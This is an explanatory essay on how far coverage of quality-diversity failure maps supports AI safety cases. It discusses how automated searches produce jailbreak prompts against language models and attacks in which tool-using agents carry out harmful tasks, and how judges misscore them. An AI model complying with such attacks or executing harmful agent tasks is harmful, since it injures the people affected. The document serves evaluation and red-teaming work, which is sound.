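# What Coverage of a Failure Map Can and Cannot Justify in a Safety Argument

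## How a failure map is made and what a safety argument asks of it

A failure map is a grid that records how badly a system misbehaves under different kinds of test. Each axis is a measurable property of the tests, and each cell is one combination of values for those properties. Each cell holds the worst behaviour that an automated search has found there. Researchers have made such maps for image classifiers, robots and, since 2024, language models. The map's coverage is the percentage of cells the search has reached. Because coverage rises as testing goes on, people can easily read it as a measure of safety. Whether that reading is justified depends on how the search fills the grid and what a safety argument has to establish.

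*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that reads handwritten digits. Its map had the stroke's boldness on one axis and the stroke's discontinuity, or how broken the line is, on the other. For each cell, the search looked for the image with the lowest score, which was the program's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. A score below zero meant the program misread the digit. Some cells of the finished map held misread digits and others held only near misses, so a filled cell does not necessarily contain a failure.

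### How the search fills the grid

Most failure maps are made with a search algorithm called MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). Mouret and Clune developed it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) with design problems in mind. An engineer, for example, might want to see the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight, not just the fastest overall. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity method, so called because it keeps the best result in each of many different cells. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) compares such methods to natural evolution, which optimises within each niche.

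Suppose a company has built a customer-service assistant and wants to find the requests that make the assistant break its rules. The company needs a severity score, usually from 0 to 1, for how bad a response is. It also needs descriptors, the measured properties of a test that serve as the map's axes and determine which cell the test falls in. It chooses how indirectly the user puts the request and how much authority the user claims. Dividing each into ten levels gives 100 cells. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped language models along the same two axes, which it calls query indirection and authority framing.

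The search begins with a batch of random tests. It runs each one on the assistant, scores the response and puts the test in the cell that matches its descriptors. If two tests land in the same cell, the search keeps the more severe one. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, copies the test stored there, alters the copy, runs it and measures its descriptors and severity. The search stores the copy if the matching cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring test, and discards it otherwise. The test stored in a cell is its elite, and the elites together form the archive, from which the company draws the map. The search stops when the budget runs out or when the archive meets some condition, such as a chosen share of filled cells.

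Suppose the search picks a test at indirectness level 3 and authority level 4, with a severity of 0.2. It alters the test so that the user claims more authority, and the new version is at indirectness level 3 and authority level 7, with a severity of 0.5. The elite at those levels had a severity of 0.4, so the new test replaces it. If the new test had scored 0.3, the search would have discarded it, even though it provoked worse behaviour than its parent did.

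Let *X*<sub>c</sub> be the set of all possible tests in cell *c*, and let *s*(*x*) be the severity that test *x* produces. For each cell, the search tries to find the *x* in *X*<sub>c</sub> with the largest *s*(*x*). The archive holds the largest *s*(*x*) among the tests that the search ran in that cell.

Altering stored tests works better than drawing new ones at random, because random tests cluster. If most of them land in the middle of the map, the corners stay empty, whereas a chain of small alterations can reach them one cell at a time. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in one experiment on small neural networks. Most elites came from parents in the same region of the map, but lineages often passed through many regions before producing a strong result.

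### From one worst case to many failures

One drawback of an ordinary search for the single worst failure is repetition. Mouret and Clune describe earlier work on soft robots in which each run settled on one kind of design and spent most of its time on close relatives of it. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) tested models that grade the individual steps of reasoning. They write that a search for attacks with one objective also tends to return many variants of the same strategy, while a handwritten test suite contains only the failures its designer thought of.

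The other drawback is that the worst case may be of little interest. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) took MAP-Elites, which had been used to find good designs, and used it to find failures in a robot arm that guesses which object a person with a joystick wants to grasp. The most damaging scenario is a person who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find and unlikely to happen. Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how noisy the person's input could be, and how close together the objects could stand, before the robot failed. In their map, they found a failure they had not expected. When two bottles were lined up in front of the robot, one behind the other, the robot never reached the right one, even when the simulated user steered almost perfectly.

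*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to language models. Its main grid also had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. One language model, the mutator, rewrote a stored prompt, and a second, the target, answered it. A third, the judge, compared that answer with the target's response to the cell's current elite, and the search kept whichever prompt had led to the more unsafe response. Unlike MAP-Elites, the search chose the destination cell first and prompted the mutator to write for it, so no separate classifier checked afterwards that the prompt belonged there.

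After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe answers from two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% did so from two other open models. Samvelyan and colleagues had to discard new prompts that were too similar to the ones they were made from. Without that filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. A full grid of failures can therefore contain far fewer distinct failures than it has cells.

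They then tried to repair one of the Llama models. They built 15 archives, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. The success rate of those unseen attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, it reached a success rate of 39%. The 300 prompts had come from searches against the old model, and a new search could adapt to the retrained one. Retraining did make the model safer against these attacks, but by much less than the test on stored prompts suggested.

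Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) later kept the grid of risk category and attack style in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, but trained several specialised models to write the prompts. They tested those prompts on commercial models, including GPT-5-Chat.

### Claims, evidence and reasoning

A safety argument, which engineers usually call a safety case, is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them. Regulators had traditionally checked whether a product followed set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers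 to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

A safety argument has three basic parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this layout by its common name, claims–arguments–evidence. The claim states what is supposed to be true of the system. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim true. People often leave this reasoning out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

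Buhl and colleagues add two requirements that bear on coverage. First, the argument starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so whoever wants to deploy it must make the case that it is safe. Second, the claim must concern an outcome. In their sketch of a safety case for an advanced AI system, the outcome is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A claim that the developer tested the system with the best available techniques describes the process and cannot replace a claim about the outcome. The same applies to a claim that testing visited 96% of the cells in a failure map.

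Feakins and colleagues go further and criticize much writing on AI safety cases for treating a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it before release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes do not crash. This view is compatible with the demand for outcomes, since a record of careful design can be evidence for a claim about outcomes. But it means that a failure map, however full, would be only one piece of evidence among several.

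These complaints arise because a tester needs only one example to show that a failure exists, but has to account for every input, including those nobody tried, to show that none exists. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* (1969) that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...", because a program has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Hillel Wayne discusses an exception in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a program accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can try every one, and the tests then amount to a proof, but nobody can try every sentence a customer might type.

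The same difference applies to each cell of a failure map. A cell's true severity is the worst severity that any test in it could produce. If the judge scored the elite correctly, the elite's score can fall short of the true severity but cannot exceed it. An elite at 0.9 therefore proves that the cell is dangerous, while an elite at 0.1 proves only that the cell's true severity is at least 0.1. The low score gives no reassurance without some further reason to think that the search would have found a worse failure if it existed.

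Some entries on a failure map may be false alarms, because the automatic judge can be wrong. In a trial of Rainbow Teaming on cybersecurity prompts, the judge marked every stored prompt as a success against all four target models, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94% of them. A tester can check for false alarms by looking at the stored examples, but can't check for failures the search missed in this way, because the map has no examples of them.

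### The company's map

The company's search has now finished. It reached 96 of the 100 cells. In 90 of these it found no behaviour severe enough to count as a failure. It found failures in the other 6, and the engineers repaired the assistant so that the stored tests no longer provoke them. The search never reached the remaining 4 cells. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell can stay empty either because no test with that combination of properties can exist or because the search failed to produce one that can. The map does not show which reason applies.

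The conclusion a manager might well draw from these results, "96% covered and no known failures, so the assistant is safe," has a claim and evidence but lacks the reasoning to connect them. The 96% is visited coverage, the share of cells in which the search ran at least one valid test. It is not the share where the search found failures or the share with a justified upper limit on severity. The 90 quiet cells support the claim only if the search was good enough to find a serious failure in them. The 6 repaired cells support it only if the repair extends to tests that nobody stored, and Shihab and Afrin do not call a cell repaired merely because one example from it went into training. The company has no test results for the 4 empty cells.

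Coverage also depends on the choice of grid. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) treats automatically written test suites for airline and retail customer-service agents as archives. The airline suite crossed 30 policy requirements with 3 kinds of scenario and filled all 90 cells. Yadav then deleted the rule on cancellations within 24 hours from the agent's instructions. The grid had no cell for this defect, and none of the 90 scenarios exercised the deleted rule.

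A search can cover almost every cell and still miss the one with the highest severity. For this reason, Shihab and Afrin reject a quantitative version of the manager's conclusion, in which dealing with a fraction *ρ* of the cells leaves a worst failure only 1 − *ρ* times as severe as the worst one at the start. For the company's map, that would be 4% of the original severity, which many managers would accept.

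## What the coverage figure counts

The company's 96% is visited coverage, but some studies use "coverage" for the share of cells in which a search found failures. A manager who hears "96% coverage" may think 96% of the map is safe. Shihab and Afrin treat these as three separate quantities and set rules for counting each.

### Three kinds of coverage

For a map with *M* cells, visited coverage is the number of cells in which the search scored at least one valid test, divided by *M*. A cell counts whether or not the test caused a failure.

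Failing coverage is the number of cells whose elite has a severity above a stated threshold *ξ*, divided by *M*. A cell counts once, however many failures the search found in it. Every failing cell is also a visited cell, so failing coverage cannot exceed visited coverage.

Cleared coverage is the number of cells with a justified upper limit on severity, *ε*, divided by *M*. After a repair, a cell becomes a candidate when a new search, started independently of the tests used in the repair, finds nothing worse than *ε* within a fixed budget. But this search could miss a failure just as the first one could. Someone still has to justify a true upper limit from the search result, and Shihab and Afrin's theorems on cleared coverage hold only for cells with such a limit.

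The company's visited coverage is 96%. Its failing coverage was 6% before the repair and is unknown now, because the engineers have checked only the stored tests. Its cleared coverage is 0%. If a new search visited the same 96 cells and found no failures, the company would have 96 candidates, but its cleared coverage would still be 0%.

High failing coverage is bad news about the system, although a researcher presenting a new search method may welcome it. High visited coverage is neutral, because it means that the search reached much of the map, where the system may have behaved well or badly.

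Failing coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Shihab and Afrin searched for edits that turn correct reasoning into wrong reasoning but raise the score a grading model gives it. Their map had 25 cells, and they counted any increase as a failure. The search found failures in 10 cells (40% failing coverage) for a grader from the Qwen family and in all 25 for a grader from the RLHFlow project. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest increase was 0.005 for the RLHFlow grader, compared with 0.294 for the Qwen grader. With a threshold of 0.01, the RLHFlow grader's failing coverage would drop from 100% to 0%.

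Failing coverage also depends on the search method. With the same budget on the Qwen grader, random edits found failures in 12 cells, while a search for the single worst failure found them in 3. If the scoring is accurate, failing coverage is therefore a lower bound on the share of cells that contain a failure, and a different search might find more.

### Empty cells and the size of the grid

On a map that displays only failures, a blank cell may be impossible to fill, unreached, or tested without a failure. A cell in which the search ran 500 harmless tests looks the same as one in which it ran none. If the company had drawn its map this way before the repair, 94 cells would have been blank. The search had tested 90 of these and had never reached the other 4. Shihab and Afrin warn that failing coverage, reported alone, hides this difference.

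A log of attempts would help tell these cases apart. If the search tried 200 times to write a request for an empty cell and every attempt landed in another cell, the combination may be impossible, or at least very rare. If the search never tried, the company can't learn anything from the empty cell. Even with a log, the company can't prove that a cell is impossible, because another method might succeed.

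The size of the grid changes the coverage figure even when the assistant stays the same. If the company divides each axis into 20 levels instead of 10, the grid has 400 cells. The 96 stored tests came from different cells on the original grid, so they still occupy 96 cells on the finer one, and visited coverage falls to 24%. (It would be higher if the company had also kept the tests that the search discarded.) If the company instead merges neighbouring levels to make a grid of 25 cells, each new cell combines four old ones and is empty only if all four were empty. Visited coverage then rises to 100%, unless the 4 empty cells form exactly one of the new cells.

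The developer also chooses the denominator. If the engineers showed that 2 of the 4 empty cells describe impossible requests, they could fairly remove them and report 96 out of 98, or 98%. It would be unfair to remove cells just because the search failed to fill them, since that rule would give the company 100% coverage, as it would for any search that stopped early. A developer can also divide the number of failing cells by the number of visited cells instead of all cells. This barely changes the company's figure, since 6 out of 96 is close to 6 out of 100, but on a half-empty map it can change the figure a lot.

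### A map of three language models

A study from February 2026 mapped three language models along the two axes that the company uses. The grid had 25 levels on each axis, or 625 cells, and the search sent 15,000 queries to each model. Two other language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged how far each response departed from the behaviour the model's developer intended, across ten categories of harm. The score ran from 0 to 1, and a cell counted as failing if its score was above 0.5.

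| Model | Visited cells | Visited coverage | Failing cells | Failing coverage | Failing share of visited cells | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 63.04% | 370 | 59.2% | 93.9% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36.32% | 146 | 23.4% | 64.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 72.32% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.47 |

The model with the highest visited coverage had no failing cells. Llama-3-8B had the next highest, and nearly every cell the search reached on it was failing. Visited coverage alone is therefore not enough to rank the three models by safety.

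The study also reports the sum of the scores of all filled cells, a common summary in quality-diversity research. The total is 213.2 for GPT-5-Mini and 165.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5-Mini has no failing cells, but its total is higher because the search filled about twice as many cells for it.

The researchers compared their search, MAP-Elites, with other methods, including PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly refines an attack based on the target's answers. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells, or 63.20% of the grid, but only 73 of them were failing. MAP-Elites filled 36.32% and found 146 failing cells. A developer who chose the search with the higher visited coverage would have found half as many failing cells.

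PAIR filled 395 cells on the same model and grid where MAP-Elites filled 227, so at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty could be filled. This supports the researchers' suggestion that large parts of the grid were hard to fill because of the way their MAP-Elites search altered prompts.

Small differences between these figures mean little, because an appendix to the study shows a wide spread between repeated runs. On Llama-3-8B, for example, MAP-Elites filled 394 cells and PAIR filled 384, a gap that could easily disappear or reverse if someone ran both searches again. The difference between 370 failing cells on one model and none on another is much harder to attribute to chance.

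In the Llama-3-8B comparison, the row for GCG, a method that uses a model's internal gradients to build attack strings, can't be right as it stands. It lists a visited coverage of 7.20%, which is 45 cells, but 173 failing cells. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the two columns count different things for this method.

### The ceiling at 0.50

GPT-5-Mini's result of zero failures depends on where the threshold lies. MAP-Elites, PAIR and a third method that searches a tree of possible prompts each reached a maximum score of exactly 0.50 against the model, and the researchers counted only scores above 0.5 as failures. They interpret this ceiling as a sign of strong safety training.

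Another explanation is possible, though it is an inference and not a finding of the study. An appendix lists a weight of 0.5 for combining the judges' scores. If this means that each judge supplies half of the final score, a response will score exactly 0.50 when one judge rates it 1 and the other rates it 0, or when the software records a zero because it can't read the other judge's reply. GPT-5-Mini could therefore have given answers that one judge considered as bad as possible, and the map would still show no failures. But both judges may have rated the worst responses 0.5, in which case the researchers' reading is more plausible.

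Two other results make the ceiling look odd. GPT-5-Mini's average score was 0.47, just below the threshold and not near zero. On GPT-OSS-20B, GCG filled 217 cells without scoring above 0.5 in any of them, while random prompts filled only 5 cells and reached 0.97. So this scorer seems able to get stuck at 0.5 on more than one model. The researchers could test this by publishing the two judges' scores separately and asking people to read a sample of the responses that scored 0.50. They name human validation as an important next step.

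Until someone does this, the zero in the table supports only the claim that no search produced a response that this scorer rated above 0.5. If the researchers had also counted a score of exactly 0.5 as a failure, GPT-5-Mini would have had at least one failing cell and probably many, since they describe its map as a plateau at about 0.5.

The study also reports figures for a simpler scorer, a toxicity classifier that detects threats and hate speech but often misses harmful advice in a neutral tone. With this scorer, visited coverage hardly changes on any of the models, but the number of failing cells drops from 370 to 288 on Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 on GPT-OSS-20B. This pattern makes sense because the scorer affects whether a test counts as a failure, but not which cell it falls in. The exact numbers are less trustworthy, because the average score falls by 22% on all three models. That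 would be a strange coincidence in three separate runs, so the figures may be estimates.

### Errors in the scoring model

A judge can go wrong by missing real failures or by flagging harmless responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how the two errors combine. Let *α* be the true share of responses that are failures, *t* the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The failure rate that a tester should expect to measure is

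*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each but makes different mistakes on the two. If it flags 76% of the first system's real failures and 16% of its harmless responses, the measured failure rate is 46%. If the figures for the second system are 90% and 30%, its measured rate is 60%. The second system looks clearly worse, though the two are equally safe. So a company that compares maps of its assistant before and after an update needs to know that the judge errs in the same way on both versions, not just that it is accurate overall.

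False alarms are a bigger problem on a failure map than in an average, because each cell keeps its highest score. Suppose the search runs 100 tests in a cell with no real failures, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The average would barely move, but the cell would probably count as failing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes the same danger in attacks that generate many candidates and so accumulate false positives. A search for failures also produces many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and the paper notes that judges become less reliable when they score responses to them.

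Missed failures do more damage to a safety argument, because they make a dangerous cell look quiet. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with human votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the responses people had labelled as failures, while three general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65%. When these models flagged a response, they were usually right. If the company used the weakest of them as its judge, it could trust most of its failing cells but would learn almost nothing from its quiet ones.

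Repeated tests only partly make up for this. If a judge catches 6% of failures and the search produces ten in one cell, the judge has a 46% chance of flagging at least one, assuming its errors are independent. Often they won't be, because a judge that doesn't classify fake reviews as harmful will probably miss the tenth as well as the first.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) compares eight scoring methods on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The measured success rates for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when a 3 or higher counted as a success but 1.3% when only a 5 did. The ranking of the models also depended on the scoring method. One classifier found the older model more than twice as vulnerable as the newer one, and another found the reverse. A human annotator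 saw little difference between the two models.

Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two scoring methods flagged the story as violent and two others treated it as a parody. A company has to decide what it considers a failure before it can say whether its judge is accurate. For a customer-service assistant, failures might include promising a refund the customer isn't owed, which a general safety classifier isn't designed to flag.

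Wan and colleagues' results also suggest a way to look for missed failures with little human reading. All eight methods agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 that the annotator had labelled as successful attacks. The company could run several judges on the tests from its quiet cells, including those the search discarded, and ask people to read only the responses on which the judges disagree. The exact numbers might differ with other readers, because the annotator was one of the paper's authors working alone. This method also can't find failures that every judge misses.

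A scorer can also break completely. Shihab and Afrin tried to test a third grading model, Skywork-o1, but their software couldn't read its scores and returned zero every time. The result was a failing coverage of 0% and a largest increase of zero, the same as for a perfectly robust model. They excluded the run and recommend checking the software on examples with known scores before starting a search. The company could similarly test its judge on responses that staff already know to be bad.

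### Two smaller maps

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, used a grid with three axes: six attack strategies (such as role-play), six text encodings (such as a letter-substitution cipher), and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%. Coverage stopped rising after about 20 of the 30 rounds. Mitra takes this as a sign that the budget was large enough, but a search can also level off because its methods can't fill any more cells.

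The low figure may result more from the length axis than from the search. Six strategies and six encodings make 36 combinations, and every prompt carried the same short placeholder request, so each combination may only be able to produce prompts of about one length. If the search filled every combination once, dropping the length axis would raise coverage from 16.7% to 100%. If it filled only ten combinations, each at several lengths, coverage without the length axis would be 28%. Mitra reports more than ten combinations for each model, which doesn't settle the question.

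Mitra's judge looked for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and gave ambiguous answers a score of 0.4. In a manual check of 50 responses, it had misjudged about 12%, mostly by scoring evasive answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored no higher than 0.4 with any of the six strategies. The scores on GPT-5-Mini also stopped at one fixed value, but the cause is easier to see here because 0.4 is the only score the judge can give between refusal and compliance. Answers that give away different amounts can therefore receive the same score, so the search can't rank them and move towards a serious failure. For this reason, Mitra doesn't claim that the model would withstand a larger search.

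*T-MAP* (2026) tested AI agents that can use tools, for example to send email or run code. Its grid crossed eight categories of risk with eight attack styles, and an attack counted as fully successful only if the agent carried out the harmful task. The judge model's ratings of 96 attacks had a correlation of 0.83 with human annotators' ratings. Its correlations with three other language models were higher, between 0.89 and 0.97, so agreement among models may overstate how well a judge matches people.

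The search achieved full success in 57.8% of the cells on average, or about 37 of the 64. But *T-MAP* warns that "archive coverage is not a definitive measure of true diversity". An attacker could phrase a request in eight different styles and fill eight cells, while the agent takes exactly the same steps each time. To check for this, *T-MAP* counts the different sequences of tool calls that led to a fully successful attack. The average was 21.8, even including tests that never made it into the archive. Since that is fewer than the number of successful cells, some of those cells must have held differently worded attacks that produced the same sequence of tool calls.

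## What a cell stands for

Some of the attacks in *T-MAP* filled different cells even though the agent took the same steps each time. One cell can also hold requests that a system handles quite differently. On the company's map, a supposed manager's request for a refund and a supposed police officer's request for another customer's address could share a cell, as long as they were equally indirect and claimed equal authority. The assistant might refuse the refund but give out the address. If the search had tried only refunds in that cell, the map would show no failure there.

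A cell with few or no failures is therefore reassuring only if the tests run in it represent the tests that nobody ran. The axes also have to separate the failures that matter, so that each serious kind is visible somewhere on the grid. Software testers have argued since the 1970s about whether one test can represent a group of inputs. The evidence on choosing axes for AI agents is much newer and sparser.

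### When one test is enough

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that testing can show the absence of errors if the rule for choosing tests is both reliable and valid. Zhu, Hall and May explain the two terms in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. A rule is reliable if a program that passes one set of tests satisfying the rule passes every such set. A rule is valid if, for every error in the program, some set of tests that satisfies the rule would reveal it.

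The proof starts by assuming that the program has an error. Because the rule is valid, some set of tests would reveal the error, and because the rule is reliable, the set that the tester ran would have failed too. So if that set passed, the program has no error.

The simplest rule for testing with a failure map is to run one test in every cell. This rule is valid if every possible input belongs to some cell, because the tester could then pick any input that fails. Reliability is much harder to achieve. If every cell contains at least one harmless input, a tester could pick only harmless inputs and see no failures. So if the program has any failures, the rule is reliable only when at least one cell contains only failing inputs.

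Goodenough and Gerhart knew that reliability was the difficult part, and gave examples where even testing every path through a program wasn't enough. According to Zhu and colleagues, Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule is both reliable and valid for every program. Weyuker and Ostrand added in 1980 that any rule has at least one of the two properties for a given program. Reliability alone gives little assurance, because a rule that can never reveal the program's errors produces passing tests every time and therefore counts as reliable.

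Weyuker and Ostrand looked instead at single groups of inputs, and called a group "revealing" if one test shows whether the program handles every input in it correctly. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls a group "homogeneous" if its members either all succeed or all fail, so a homogeneous cell needs only one test. However, *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) notes that it is extremely unusual for every group to be homogeneous.

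If a cell is not homogeneous, the number of tests in it matters. If 5% of the requests in a cell cause failures, one random test misses them 95% of the time, and 20 tests miss them 36% of the time. Bringing the chance of a miss below 5% takes 59 tests per cell, or nearly 6,000 for the company's whole grid. If only one request in 1,000 causes a failure, 59 tests miss every failure 94% of the time.

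In theory, a tester can construct perfectly homogeneous cells. Hamlet and Taylor use the example of a program that reads three lengths and names the type of triangle they form. If the tester groups the inputs by both the correct answer and the program's answer, one cell contains every isosceles triangle that the program calls equilateral, and all of these are failures. The program is correct exactly when all such mismatched cells are empty. Testing can't establish that, because the tests may have missed the failing inputs by chance.

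The company would have the same problem if it drew a map with a cell for "promised a refund the customer wasn't owed". Everything in that cell would be a failure, but an empty cell wouldn't show that no request could cause one.

After a failure in use, someone can always say that a finer grid would have separated the failing input from the harmless ones around it. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to shooting an arrow and then painting the target where it lands. Shihab and Afrin replace the assumption that inputs in a cell behave the same with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast severity can change between similar inputs.

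### Testing by cell against testing at random

Partition testing divides a program's inputs into groups and tests each group, while random testing ignores the groups and draws inputs at random from the whole range. Chen and colleagues trace the dispute over the two methods to two textbooks from the late 1970s. One dismissed random testing as probably the poorest method, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

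Let *θ* be the share of all inputs that cause a failure. If a tester draws *n* inputs at random and independently, the chance of catching at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *θ*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For partition testing, let *θ*<sub>i</sub> be the share of inputs in cell *i* that cause a failure, and *n*<sub>i</sub> the number of tests there. The chance of catching at least one failure is

1 − ∏<sub>i</sub> (1 − *θ*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*<sub>i</sub></sup>,

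where ∏ means that the terms for all the cells are multiplied together.

Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, with 10 in a small cell and 990 in a large one, and the tester can run only two tests. If every input in the small cell fails and none in the large cell does, partition testing, which puts one test in each cell, always finds a failure. Random testing finds one only 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>, or about 2%, of the time.

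Now suppose that no inputs in the small cell fail and 99 of the 990 inputs in the large cell do. In partition testing, the first test goes to the small cell and can't find a failure, and the second has a 10% chance of finding one. In random testing, each of the two tests has an almost 10% chance, so together they find a failure about 19% of the time. Dividing the inputs into cells makes the testing worse here because half of the tests go to 1% of the inputs.

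Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all cells are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and colleagues report the more general result that partition testing is guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing, wherever the failures are, only if the number of tests in each cell is proportional to the cell's size. In the example, that would take 100 tests, with one in the small cell and 99 in the large one. Partition testing would still be certain to find the failures in the small cell, while random testing would have a 63% chance. Both methods would almost certainly find the failures in the large cell.

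The search behind a failure map, by contrast, picks a cell for plain requests from ordinary customers as often as a cell for heavily disguised requests from people posing as executives, even though the first may contain far more possible requests. The company's search could therefore be worse than a random sample at finding a fault spread thinly across ordinary requests.

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulating programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 cells. In each cell, the program had a 2% chance of failing on almost every input, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. They found little difference between the methods. With 25 cells, 32 random tests did as well as one test in each cell. This surprised Hamlet and Taylor so much that they reran the simulation with different numbers of cells and tests and different degrees of homogeneity.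 Partition testing always did better, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective.

The gap widened when Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone cells less likely to receive a random test. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage from extra tests where failures are likely, and that homogeneity matters much less than most testers had assumed. They suggested "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program that have failed before or that a designer feels uneasy about. For the company, this might mean extra tests on a refund policy it rewrote last month.

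These comparisons treat the failure rates as fixed. Gutjahr (1999) modelled them as uncertain, which they are before testing, and found that partition testing then compares more favourably with random testing. For example, two cells of equal size might each have an independent 10% chance of failing on every input, and otherwise fail on none. One test in each cell catches a failure 19% of the time. Two random tests catch one only 14.5% of the time, because half the time they land in the same cell and the second test adds nothing. The company doesn't know where its assistant fails, so it had good reason to spread its tests over the grid.

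The chance of catching at least one failure can also be a misleading measure. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) points out that a method that readily finds small faults may leave a program less reliable than one that finds a large fault less often. In the example with 1,000 inputs, partition testing is certain to find the fault that affects 1% of inputs but usually misses the one that affects 9.9%. This drawback matters less when a rare failure would be catastrophic. Hamlet and Taylor regard partition testing as the only way to look for such failures, because random tests may never reach them.

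Defining and sampling cells also takes time. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul studied an ideal method that knows the homogeneous groups of inputs and tests each group exactly once. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, this method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test to show that a program works for 90% of its inputs sooner, on average, than random testing does. They note that real methods only approximate the ideal groups, so they test some groups repeatedly and others not at all.

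Even without these complications, one test per cell is weak evidence. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one clean test in each of 100 groups gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. The tests from the company's 6 repaired cells add little. Hamlet and Taylor see no reason to think a set of tests has any further significance once developers have fixed the faults it exposed.

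All these figures are for tests drawn independently within each cell, whereas a quality-diversity search builds each test from an earlier one. If severity rises gradually on the way to a failure, the search can follow the rise and find something that random tests would miss. If the failing requests sit among harmless ones that all score zero, the scores can't guide the search, and it may produce many near copies of the same request. In Shihab and Afrin's results on the Qwen grader, random edits even found failures in more cells than the search did. Before the company treats 500 tests without a failure in a cell as independent, it should check how much they differ from each other.

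### Failures without an axis

Designers usually choose the axes before the search begins. Wang and colleagues, for example, define diversity by risk category and attack style, so an attack that is new in some other respect doesn't count as new. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge a similar limit in their 25-cell grid, where two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning and entirely new kinds of edit may not fit any cell.

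Yadav tested the choice of axes directly by breaking an airline's customer-service agent in seven ways and checking whether tests covering the full grid of 30 policy requirements and 3 kinds of scenario detected the defects. The kinds of scenario were: a straightforward request, an edge case, and an awkward but legitimate request. Yadav deleted the cancellation rule, reversed another rule, removed the tool for cancelling reservations, and renamed a parameter in a different tool. The other three changes were forcing the agent to transfer every customer to a human, cutting the policy document to its first 40%, and cutting the conversation history to its last four turns.

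Each version of the agent was tested on the 90 generated scenarios and 50 hand-written tasks. Yadav counted a defect as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. By this standard, the generated scenarios detected one of the seven defects and the hand-written tasks detected none.

A simple count explains most of these misses. Let *N* be the number of tests in a suite, and let *b* be the number that involve the broken part and that the intact agent passes. The defect can turn at most *b* passes into failures, so it can lower the overall pass rate by at most *b*/*N*. For the cancellation tool, 12 of the 90 generated scenarios involved the tool, and the intact agent passed 8 of them. Breaking the tool could therefore lower the pass rate by at most 8/90, or 8.9%, which is below the 10% threshold. Even if the tool had failed completely,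 the drop would have reached the threshold only if chance or side effects elsewhere had lowered the pass rate further.

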